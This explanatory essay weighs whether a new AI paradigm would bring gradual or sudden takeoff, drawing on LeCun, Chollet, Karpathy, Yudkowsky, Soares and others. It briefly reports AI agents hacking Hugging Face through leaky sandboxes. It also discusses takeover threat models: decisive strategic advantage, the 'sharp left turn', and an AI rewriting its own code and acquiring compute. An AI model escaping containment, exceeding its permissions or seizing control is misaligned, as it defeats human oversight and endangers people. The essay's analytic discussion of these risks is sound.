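# If AI needs a new paradigm, will the transition be gradual or sudden?

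## The shared premise and the separate question of speed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can learn and do essentially any intellectual work a person can. The systems that come closest to it in 2026 are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human text. They then tune it with human feedback and with practice on tasks such as coding, where software can check the answer. Finally, they freeze the numbers and release the model. It can still reason at length, look things up and use software tools, but nothing it does in use changes the network.

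A paradigm is a basic way of building and training AI, such as the one behind today's language models. For years, companies have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means using larger networks, more data and more computing power. Many researchers believe that language models lack something general intelligence requires, however much companies scale them. People who share this missing-ingredient premise disagree sharply about what comes next. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, expects gradual progress over years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a compact learning algorithm that quickly becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than people at working things out in essentially every field.

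### What the missing ingredient might be

The mildest version of the premise is that language models need an added component. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list near-unlimited context, working memory, learning after release and robust decision-making in interactive settings as candidates. They call such additions "evolutions" of the current paradigm because a large research community is already working on them with frontier-scale models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures, which they consider nearly impossible to predict.

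*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, profiles people trying to build those alternatives. One of them, the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao, still wants to add a part, explicit symbolic reasoning, which is unfashionable now but dominated AI fifty years ago.

David Silver would change the training method. He led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, and worked on AlphaZero, a program that beat the chess engine Stockfish without training on example games. Language-model companies already use reinforcement learning to refine a network that got most of its knowledge from human text. Silver wants to train without the human text, so that the intelligence comes from trial and error.

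LeCun would replace the language model. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes predictions at that level, without trying to reproduce every word or pixel. Another part of the system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons elsewhere. This plan would still keep much of current AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, points out that LeCun objects to language models and may well expect the first AGI to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, thinks AGI will have to combine deep learning with something else. So two people who say "we need a new paradigm" may have very different amounts of work in mind.

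Four ingredients come up most often:

- A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions.
- Continual learning is learning lastingly from experience after release, as a person does in a job.
- Efficient learning is getting good at something from few examples: Florida asks learner drivers for 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving AI has covered more than 200 million miles.
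- Planning is breaking a distant goal into steps and sub-steps and weighing them before acting.

Calling these ingredients "missing" is sometimes too strong. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. That looks like at least a small world model. But in a more recent experiment, which Transformer also describes, researchers trained models to give near-flawless driving directions for New York City and found an internal map full of nonsensical routes. Language models may have some of the ingredients in a patchy form, and much of the debate is about whether more scale would fill in the gaps.

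### Who holds the premise

The figure people usually cite comes from a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran of its community. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and about 20% were students.

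That's a big majority, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may well be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The question also covered every current approach, not only language models, and asked only about scaling. Someone who expects a language model with better memory to reach AGI in 2029 could honestly have answered "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) nonetheless cited the result alongside LeCun's remark that human-level AI won't come "by just scaling up LLMs" and judged that most academics seemed to agree with him.

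The same survey also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, and 61.8% of respondents said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described the survey as showing that a vast majority doubt neural networks alone will be enough. That is a much bolder position than doubting that scaling will be enough, and almost nobody at the leading companies is acting on it.

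Inside those companies a softer form of the premise is common. Genewein and colleagues, writing from Google DeepMind, describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field has left an age of scaling and gone back to an age of research. On the other side are people whom Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call "scaling maximalists". They name Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example. (Their report, for the research organization RAND, is itself a curiosity: language models drafted most of the text and people checked it.)

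Investors have started to back the doubters. According to Transformer, LeCun's startup AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, and Cao's Unreasonable Labs has raised $13.5 million. These are large sums for companies without products, but tiny compared with what four big technology firms are putting into AI infrastructure, which Sarma and colleagues put at more than $300 billion a year.

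### How the premise stands in December 2026

The AAAI respondents answered by early 2025, and the systems they were judging have changed a great deal since then. Language-model systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks and have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum speed-ups. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof-checking software Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

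Results like these weaken some versions of the premise. Cao worries that language models can never invent truly new things, because they only recombine what training has stored in them. But an AI system has now proved a conjecture that Aaronson and other experts had left open for years. Cao's position now holds only if new concepts count as truly new and new proofs do not, which may be right but is a narrower claim.

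Other versions of the premise have been weakened much less. Machines can check code and proofs, so companies can run reinforcement learning on them at a huge scale. But Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clear right move, and Genewein and colleagues say much the same about robust decision-making in interactive environments. Companies also still freeze the network before release, and none of the theorems is evidence about whether a system could learn an unfamiliar job over six months the way a new employee does.

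Part of the dispute is about definitions. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. A frozen model that is good enough at enough jobs could meet that standard without learning like a person. The premise would then be false under their definition but still true under a stricter one. The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. Genewein and colleagues note that the later training stages, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, have begun to overtake the original text prediction as the part of training that uses the most compute. If a company reaches AGI by adding continual learning to a language model, both camps will probably claim to have been right.

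So the premise is still open, and weaker than it was in early 2025. Suppose, though, that it's true. What follows about speed?

### When it comes and how fast it goes

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI arrives. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. A person can expect the missing ingredient in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046, or human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence twenty years later.

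Arguments about new paradigms often confuse whether AI needs one with how sudden the transition would be. The need for a new paradigm doesn't even settle when AGI will arrive, though many people reason that it must be far off. Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last advance of a given size came t years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than x further years is t/(t + x). The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017. Nine years later, the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

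This tool is rough because it uses no information about AI beyond two dates, and a different choice of landmarks would give different answers. It still shows that "needs a breakthrough" and "decades away" are different claims, but it doesn't address takeoff.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes the best-known test of takeoff speed and says he expects a slow takeoff. He calls takeoff slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The four-year doubling has to finish first because any four years that included a one-year doubling would pass the test trivially.

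Christiano calls a takeoff slow if AI that is merely very powerful transforms the world before incredibly powerful AI exists. A slow takeoff would still feel fast to anyone living through it, since the world economy could double in four years and then double again in the next year.

Christiano's test has a weakness, which came up when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects growth to stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ends, partly because output depends on much besides technology. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely affects the economy if approval and manufacturing still take far longer. This objection seems right as far as it goes. AI could improve smoothly for a decade and still fail Christiano's test for slowness because regulators and businesses were slow to adopt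 it. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore separates capabilities takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI itself improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, meaning how quickly its effect on the world grows.

"Fast takeoff" can also refer to three events that needn't happen together. The first is a sudden technical jump, in which a new system is far better than anything before it, with no intermediate versions. The second is a short calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The third is one project pulling far ahead of everyone else, perhaps to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take control of the world. Christiano describes fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, which combines the jump with the lead. But AI could pass from human level to superintelligence in eighteen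 months through fifty small improvements, without a jump. If there were a jump, the method behind it could leak to every major laboratory in a few weeks, leaving no project ahead. A jump could also produce a system of about human ability that then takes ten years to improve much further.

### More effort or easier gains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simple way to think about calendar speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

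rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, whether from researchers, computing power or the AI itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose human-level AI scores 100 on an invented scale and superintelligence scores 200. If the world puts 1,000 units of effort a year into the problem and each point takes 100 units, AI gains 10 points a year and takeoff lasts ten years. If effort rises tenfold, as it might if governments spent much more money or AI systems took over the research, AI gains 100 points a year and takeoff lasts one year. Takeoff also lasts one year if effort stays at 1,000 units a year but each point takes only 10, which could happen if someone found a method that gets far more ability from existing computers and data.

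The two quantities can also cancel out. If effort rises tenfold and each point becomes ten times harder, takeoff is back to ten years. This is plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability needs ten times the effective compute of the step before, ability grows only linearly. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. They don't think anyone can be certain which will happen.

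The missing-ingredient premise is that recalcitrance on the language-model path becomes high: past some point, extra effort yields little progress. The premise doesn't specify how much effort progress would take under a new paradigm. Some people expect a new paradigm to need a dozen hard inventions, each useless until engineers have worked on it for years, which assumes that recalcitrance stays high after the first discovery. Others assume that it drops sharply, because they expect one compact algorithm to provide most of the missing capability.

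## LeCun and others who expect gradual progress

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks a sudden takeoff can't happen. He expects progress to stay difficult even after someone finds the new paradigm. He argues this most fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He says there that human-level AI is "not going to be an event", and that nobody will discover a secret, switch on a machine and have AGI.

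### Many missing parts

LeCun expects gradual progress mainly because AI lacks several abilities, and each is a separate research problem. Systems need to learn how the world works by watching video, remember things for a long time, reason, and plan at several levels of detail.

LeCun emphasizes video because he thinks text carries too little information. He estimated that a language model of that time was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, roughly 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex, fifty times the amount in the model's training text. Fridman objected that language is already very compressed. That seems right, so the ratio probably overstates the gap.

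Learning from video has also been slow. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next video frame. When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, and LeCun says ten years of trying to make networks fill in such details essentially failed. His JEPA design instead predicts an abstract summary of the scene. This introduced a new problem called collapse, in which the network can learn to produce the same summary for everything, making prediction trivial and useless.

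Planning has a similar gap. Engineers can build a robot dog that plans a route to the kitchen at one level and its leg movements at another, but they design both levels by hand. A person planning a trip from New York to Paris moves between many more levels, from choosing a flight to getting out of a chair. In 2024 LeCun said no one had demonstrated an AI system that could learn on its own all the levels it needed.

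He says each of these abilities will take "quite a while", and getting them to work together will take longer. He also expects researchers to run into new problems, as they did with collapse. He put the total at "at least a decade and probably much more".

LeCun expects that systems along the way will have all the characteristics of human intelligence, but at the level of a cat or a parrot. Many groups would then make these systems more capable, adding safety guardrails as they went. If one group's AI went rogue, others could use their well-behaved AI against it. His favourite comparison is the jet engine. Engineers refined turbojet designs for decades, without ever finding a general principle of turbojet safety, until a two-engine airliner could fly reliably halfway around the world.

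The jet engine comparison assumes gradual progress, so it isn't evidence that progress will be gradual. Engineers could learn from broken engines because they had many chances to try again. AI developers will get the same chances only if weaker systems fail in ways that people notice and survive, well before dangerous systems exist.

LeCun's forecast is one of slow takeoff because he expects the complete design to work early, at about the level of a cat, and then to improve slowly. His "at least a decade" is a timeline and is little evidence about takeoff speed, since a team could spend fifteen years on four components and then see them suddenly work together for the first time.

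### Why he sees no line to cross

LeCun also rejects the idea of a single scale on which AI could suddenly pass humans, because each kind of mind has a different set of skills. He describes intelligence as a collection of skills plus the ability to acquire new ones efficiently. People are better than orangutans at many things, for example, but worse at surviving in a forest.

LeCun took this further in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika for the journal Daedalus. He says human intelligence isn't general at all, because evolution specialised it for what our species needed. That is why a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago, then at chess, and he expects them to pass us at other things in some uneven order, so there will be no particular day when AI reaches "human level".

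This is a good description of AI so far, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change. Different skills can improve together if they depend on the same ability. LeCun's own definition includes one candidate, the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. A system that learned any job ten times as fast as a person might pass people in hundreds of fields within a year or two, even though the fields are separate dimensions.

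His appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems is weaker. Roughly, these results in machine learning theory mean that no learning method beats any other when you average over every possible problem. LeCun concludes that a completely general intelligence can't exist. But nearly all possible problems are random noise that nobody wants solved. An AI could be far better than people at physics, persuasion, engineering and everything else we care about without violating the theorems. In the same conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in all domains. So even on his view, AI will eventually pass us in the last domain, and the question is how soon after the others that will happen.

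### A new paradigm soon, human-level AI later

LeCun expects a revolution in AI but no sudden takeoff, which can sound inconsistent. In January 2025, in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session at Davos, he predicted a new paradigm within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030, and called it "another revolution". He said it might not have the limitations of current systems, which could not understand the physical world, maintain lasting memory, reason or do complex planning.

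LeCun's date for the new paradigm marks its start, when researchers have an architecture that works in principle, and he expects human-level AI only at the end of its development. If his 2024 estimate still stands, human-level AI won't arrive before 2034, at least four to six years after the paradigm, and he thought it would probably take much longer. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would stay high after the discovery.

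LeCun is now trying to build the new paradigm himself. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion in seed funding, a startup's first big round. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the kind of intelligence found in animals as well as people, which need not be at human level. In *'I think he's completely deluded'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company is building world models for industry. This fits his forecast of gradual progress, since an industrial customer could use a system that predicts how a machine or a chemical process will behave long before anyone has built human-level AI.

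In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS". He was just as blunt in Daedalus about small teams that claim they will reach AGI in secret within a few years. He thinks the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and expects them to spread quickly between companies. He also expects AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time", with people choosing what it works on, much as an adviser directs a doctoral student.

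LeCun's own career offers some support for a long middle period. He developed the convolutional network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s, and it became the standard method only around 2013. But once the method clearly worked, adoption was fast. He told Manyika that companies widely deployed the networks within months, and that speech recognition on phones had switched to neural networks within eighteen months of the first good results. Image and speech recognition are narrow skills, so these cases don't prove that general intelligence would follow the same course, but they make it harder to assume that a breakthrough that took years to reach will be followed by more years of difficulty.

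LeCun still expected gradual progress in October 2026. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers his remarks in Seoul on 12 October. He said AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an AI with superpowers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

By then the first serious accidents had happened. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents did what people had asked, and the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". In his picture, these incidents are like the broken engines from which engineers learn. He may be right about these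 incidents, but whether developers will always have time to fix the sandbox before a much more capable system is inside it depends on the speed of takeoff, which is the point in dispute.

### His record on language models

LeCun has a poor record of predicting what language models can't do. In January 2022, he said on Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. ChatGPT's early models could answer questions like that. In March 2024, he said language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan".

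In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities around the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, have verified the proof. After those months of work, Claude can no longer seriously be described as a model that "can't really reason".

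LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model only produces one word after another, without searching for the best answer. He said systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers even this a very primitive form of search. He also pointed out that these systems can grade their own work when they write programs or proofs. In Seoul, a month before the Riemann proof, he said current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software.

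The technical distinction is fair, but it supports LeCun's position less than it seems to. At Davos he had dismissed attempts to add reasoning and planning to language models as "warts". Those additions worked, at least in the two fields he now exempts. These fields matter most for building better AI, so they are an awkward exception for someone who expects slow progress.

After the Riemann proof, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Taken literally, this is wrong, since Waymo's cars already drive themselves. LeCun's longer version from 2024 is much better, because it asks for a car that could teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, like a 17-year-old. Waymo's huge mileage is hardly evidence that its cars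 can do this.

Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because it needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That's a reasonable answer to anyone who says AGI has arrived, but it doesn't support LeCun's older claim, because a system with only primitive reasoning would have been little use to Alpöge.

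This record partly supports LeCun's view of takeoff. AI advanced unevenly, as he describes, becoming extraordinarily good at mathematics while household robots and quick learning lagged far behind. But he also listed reasoning among the missing parts, which he expected to take a long time. Where answers can be checked, AI reasoning went from "can't really" to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years and eight months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. If LeCun was so far off about reasoning, his estimates for memory and hierarchical planning should have wide error bars too.

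### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a list of missing parts. In his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", he argues that intelligence can't be separated from its surroundings. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive. Most of what lets a modern person solve hard problems lies outside the brain, in the writing, mathematics and machines of a civilization that took thousands of years to build. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve much less than people imagine.

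Chollet then looks at systems that already improve themselves, such as science, which produces better instruments and computers that speed up further science. The resources going into science have grown exponentially, but he judges that progress has been roughly linear. Scientists make the easy discoveries first, researchers in bigger fields spend more of their time communicating, and when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. On this account, recalcitrance rises roughly as fast as optimization power.

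This is a strong argument against an AI that becomes all-powerful overnight by thinking hard in isolation, but it's much less convincing against a takeoff that lasts two years. Much of civilization's knowledge is already online, so an AI wouldn't have to rebuild it. And throughout the history of science, the number of human researchers grew while their brains stayed about the same, so we can't learn much from it about what happens when the researchers themselves get better every few months.

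Chollet has since refined his view. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, his 2019 paper, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He has also described it as a conversion ratio with an upper limit, so that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. He thinks smart people are already fairly close to the limit, and that machines' advantages will mostly be speed and memory. Even if he's right about the limit on each mind, thousands of copies of a system that learns only as well as a good scientist, each working ten times as fast, could together change the world abruptly.

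In 2025 Chollet shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. He still doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion, so someone can expect AGI sooner without expecting a more sudden transition.

### Karpathy's growth curve

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, expects gradual progress for economic reasons. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and would blend into the economy's long-run growth of around 2% a year. He said he had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in the growth figures and couldn't find it, because each spread slowly and improved over many years, so growth stayed smooth. He sees AI as a continuation of the automation under way since the Industrial Revolution.

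This forecast is much milder than Paul Christiano's "slow" takeoff. At 2% a year, an economy takes about 35 years to double. Christiano's scenario includes a doubling in four years, which would be an explosion by Karpathy's standards.

Patel objected that AI could replace labour itself, which phones never did. He also pointed out that growth has sped up before, since it was far below 2% until the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy replied that people who expect a jump tend to imagine a finished superintelligence that can do anything, whereas real systems will fail at some tasks and spread gradually through society. Both could be right, because AI's capabilities could jump while its economic impact grew smoothly.

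Karpathy has a better argument about the technology itself, drawn from his experience at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability. Getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting to 99.9%. That explains why self-driving cars took so long after the first impressive drives, and it should apply to any job in which mistakes have serious consequences.

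It applies much less when mistakes are easy to catch. A system that finds a correct proof once in a hundred attempts is very valuable if software can reject the other ninety-nine. This may be why AI has progressed so much faster in mathematics than in driving, and it suggests that the speed of takeoff could differ a lot between fields.

### When many parts could still arrive together

The many-parts argument implies a gradual arrival only if the parts mature at different times and a system with only some of them is useful. Otherwise, there could be years of modest results and then a large jump when the last part is ready.

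There is decent evidence that the parts will arrive at different times, as the gap between proofs and household chores suggests. But LeCun's own theory makes them less separate than his list implies. He told Manyika, and said much the same at Davos, that a system with a world model can reason and plan by predicting the results of possible actions and searching for a sequence that reaches the goal. So one success could deliver understanding of the physical world, reasoning and planning more or less together, leaving memory as the main gap. He could reply that a model good enough to plan the next second isn't good enough to plan the next month, and that researchers would have to add the longer horizons one at a time. That's plausible, but nobody has shown that adding them would be slow.

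It is harder to judge how useful such systems would be before they reach human level. A robot that understands a warehouse but forgets everything overnight could still earn money, and AMI Labs presumably expects customers to accept limits like that. A system as intelligent as a cat might be an impressive scientific result but have little commercial value, especially when language models can already write software. If so, people outside the field might take little notice until the system was much closer to human level.

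LeCun's own view of what is hard in AI counts against his prediction of a slow takeoff. According to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a December podcast interview, he thinks the hardest problem is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not that of a person. That is a good reason to expect a long wait for animal-level AI, but his slow takeoff depends on the climb from there to human-level AI, which he considers easier. Language models can also already do much that dogs can't, including mathematics, programming and conversation. If a new system could draw on those abilities, the animal-level stage might be short.

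## Yudkowsky, Soares and the threshold of generality

LeCun expects machines to pass people in one skill after another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI will probably reach a point where its abilities stop being a collection of separate skills and extend to almost any problem. If this threshold of generality exists, AI could improve smoothly for years and then change abruptly.

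The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up their view of superintelligence, but they don't commit to the missing-ingredient premise. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the book's companion website, they say it isn't clear. People used to say that language models could only think in a single pass, but the models now write long chains of reasoning, then review and extend them. If language models do stall, Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to find another architecture.

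Yudkowsky used to be more inclined to think that AI needs a new paradigm. In an online discussion of AI progress with Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he doubted that simply enlarging the GPT models would produce human-level AI. He said he had specific ideas about what would, but kept them to himself because he thought publishing a correct theory would be dangerous.

Their expectation of a sharp change doesn't depend on who is right about language models. On another companion page, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they say crossing the threshold might take only a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of science. They also suggest that AI may be held back by poor long-term memory and a poor ability to keep learning, and that something might "click" once researchers fix these problems. They think superintelligence would kill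 everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and that a possible fast takeoff is a reason to act early.

### How the argument changed

The argument goes back to late 2008, when Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson, an economist, based his forecast on the long-run history of growth, which by his count had sped up sharply about four times, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another such transition would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled every week to month. This takeoff would be fast, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, mainly because companies could copy software versions of human brains and use computers as skilled workers.

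Yudkowsky thought this missed the most important change, better-designed minds. No number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human, so he expected better thinking to matter far more than extra workers. He also distrusted growth curves from a period when human brains stayed the same, because the curves could change once the researchers' own minds were improving.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that takeoff comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. He compares this with a nuclear chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. The total is 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit.

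A k above 1 doesn't by itself make takeoff fast. At k = 1.01, each round of improvement is 1% bigger than the last, so the improvements double in size after about 70 rounds. That takes nearly six years if a round lasts a month, but about three days if it lasts an hour. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore also requires short rounds, which he expects because an AI could rewrite its own code and rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

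The same arithmetic suggests that a threshold can come with warning. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten while the process is still below the threshold. If k rises slowly, people should see AI research become much more productive before the process runs away.

Yudkowsky's evidence that k could exceed 1 comes mainly from human evolution. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking had been of little use, evolution would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead, our ancestors' brains kept growing until ours were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better wiring must have made additional brain more valuable. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance didn't rise steeply on the way to human intelligence.

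That is decent evidence about progress up to human intelligence, but weaker evidence about progress beyond it. Yudkowsky admits that it yields almost no numbers, and that evolution hasn't strongly favoured larger brains in very recent history. He sees no reason why progress should become much harder just past the human level. This is reasonable, but a lack of known obstacles is weak support for a forecast.

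Soares gave the argument a different emphasis in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team's AI would start to work well far outside its training and master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He called this the "sharp left turn". He said it could happen through self-improvement but didn't have to, since humans far outdo other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

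In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, takeoff starts when AI becomes good enough at improving AI. In Soares's, it can start when AI becomes general. The difference matters if AI needs a new paradigm, because in Soares's scenario a new learning method could set off takeoff even if human researchers were still doing most of the work of improving AI.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Both versions rely heavily on a comparison between human and chimpanzee brains. The two have the same main parts, and humans never evolved a special module for engineering. Our brains are three or four times larger and somewhat better wired, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a series of small biological changes crossed at least one threshold, and that the same could happen in AI.

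According to *General intelligence*, a reference article on Yudkowsky's concept, a bee is born able to build hives and a beaver able to build dams. A person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside. Shipbuilding and sword-fighting both require planning a sequence of actions and correcting movements as they happen, though the two look unrelated. A brain that got better at these shared problems would improve at both, and at many other tasks it didn't evolve to do.

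Soares expects something similar from AI training. A system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from very different tasks, so one that trains on enough of them should eventually learn to think well in general. Defenders of this view compare it to multiplication. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can almost certainly multiply three-digit numbers, because one general method is easier to build than a separate trick for each length.

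It's less clear how far this goes. A reader of Soares's essay raised a good objection to a related claim, that AI would learn to pursue goals coherently at about the same time as it became superhuman at science. The reader pointed out that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to produce far more energy didn't let people create matter in useful amounts. Similarly, physics and persuasion could share a deep structure, and an AI could still take decades to connect them.

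It also matters what changed in the brain. If greater size was enough, scaling might be all AI needs. But by Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, is 1.8 trillion, or about five successive quadruplings. The models became much better, but nobody can identify a single quadrupling that made a difference like the one between a chimpanzee and a person.

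In 2013 Yudkowsky gave a better explanation, that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. Evolution can change an organ's size fairly easily, so if a fourfold larger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. With this explanation, the comparison fits the missing-ingredient premise well.

### Whether culture explains the jump

The main rival explanation is culture. Humans can pass on what they learn, so each generation starts from the discoveries of earlier ones, while a chimpanzee mostly has to start again. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that our jump had causes specific to evolution. In a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he says the shift from biological evolution to culture suddenly made improvement orders of magnitude faster than before.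 He doesn't expect AI to repeat that shift, since companies already train it on civilization's accumulated knowledge.

The historical timing supports him. People with roughly modern brains existed for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and science is only a few centuries old. Whatever changed in the brain made science possible, but most of the visible jump came much later.

In 2021 Ngo made the related point that culture had been a sharp threshold because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from. He thought AI's effect on the world should grow more smoothly, because AI can learn from humans and people can fill in whatever it can't yet do. Yudkowsky agreed about economic output, but he thought it wrong to treat culture as a one-off. He argued that if human history contained a strange threshold, the history of AI would probably contain some of its own, and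 that AI's history only looks simpler because nobody knows it yet.

Yudkowsky had argued both sides of a long version of this exchange in 2013. He allowed that learning to share knowledge might be a gain that a species makes only once. But humans may have barely started on it, because we share knowledge slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. He then objected that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than the remaining 99%. He left the question open, and the human case isn't enough to settle it, since it is only one example and the brain and culture changed together.

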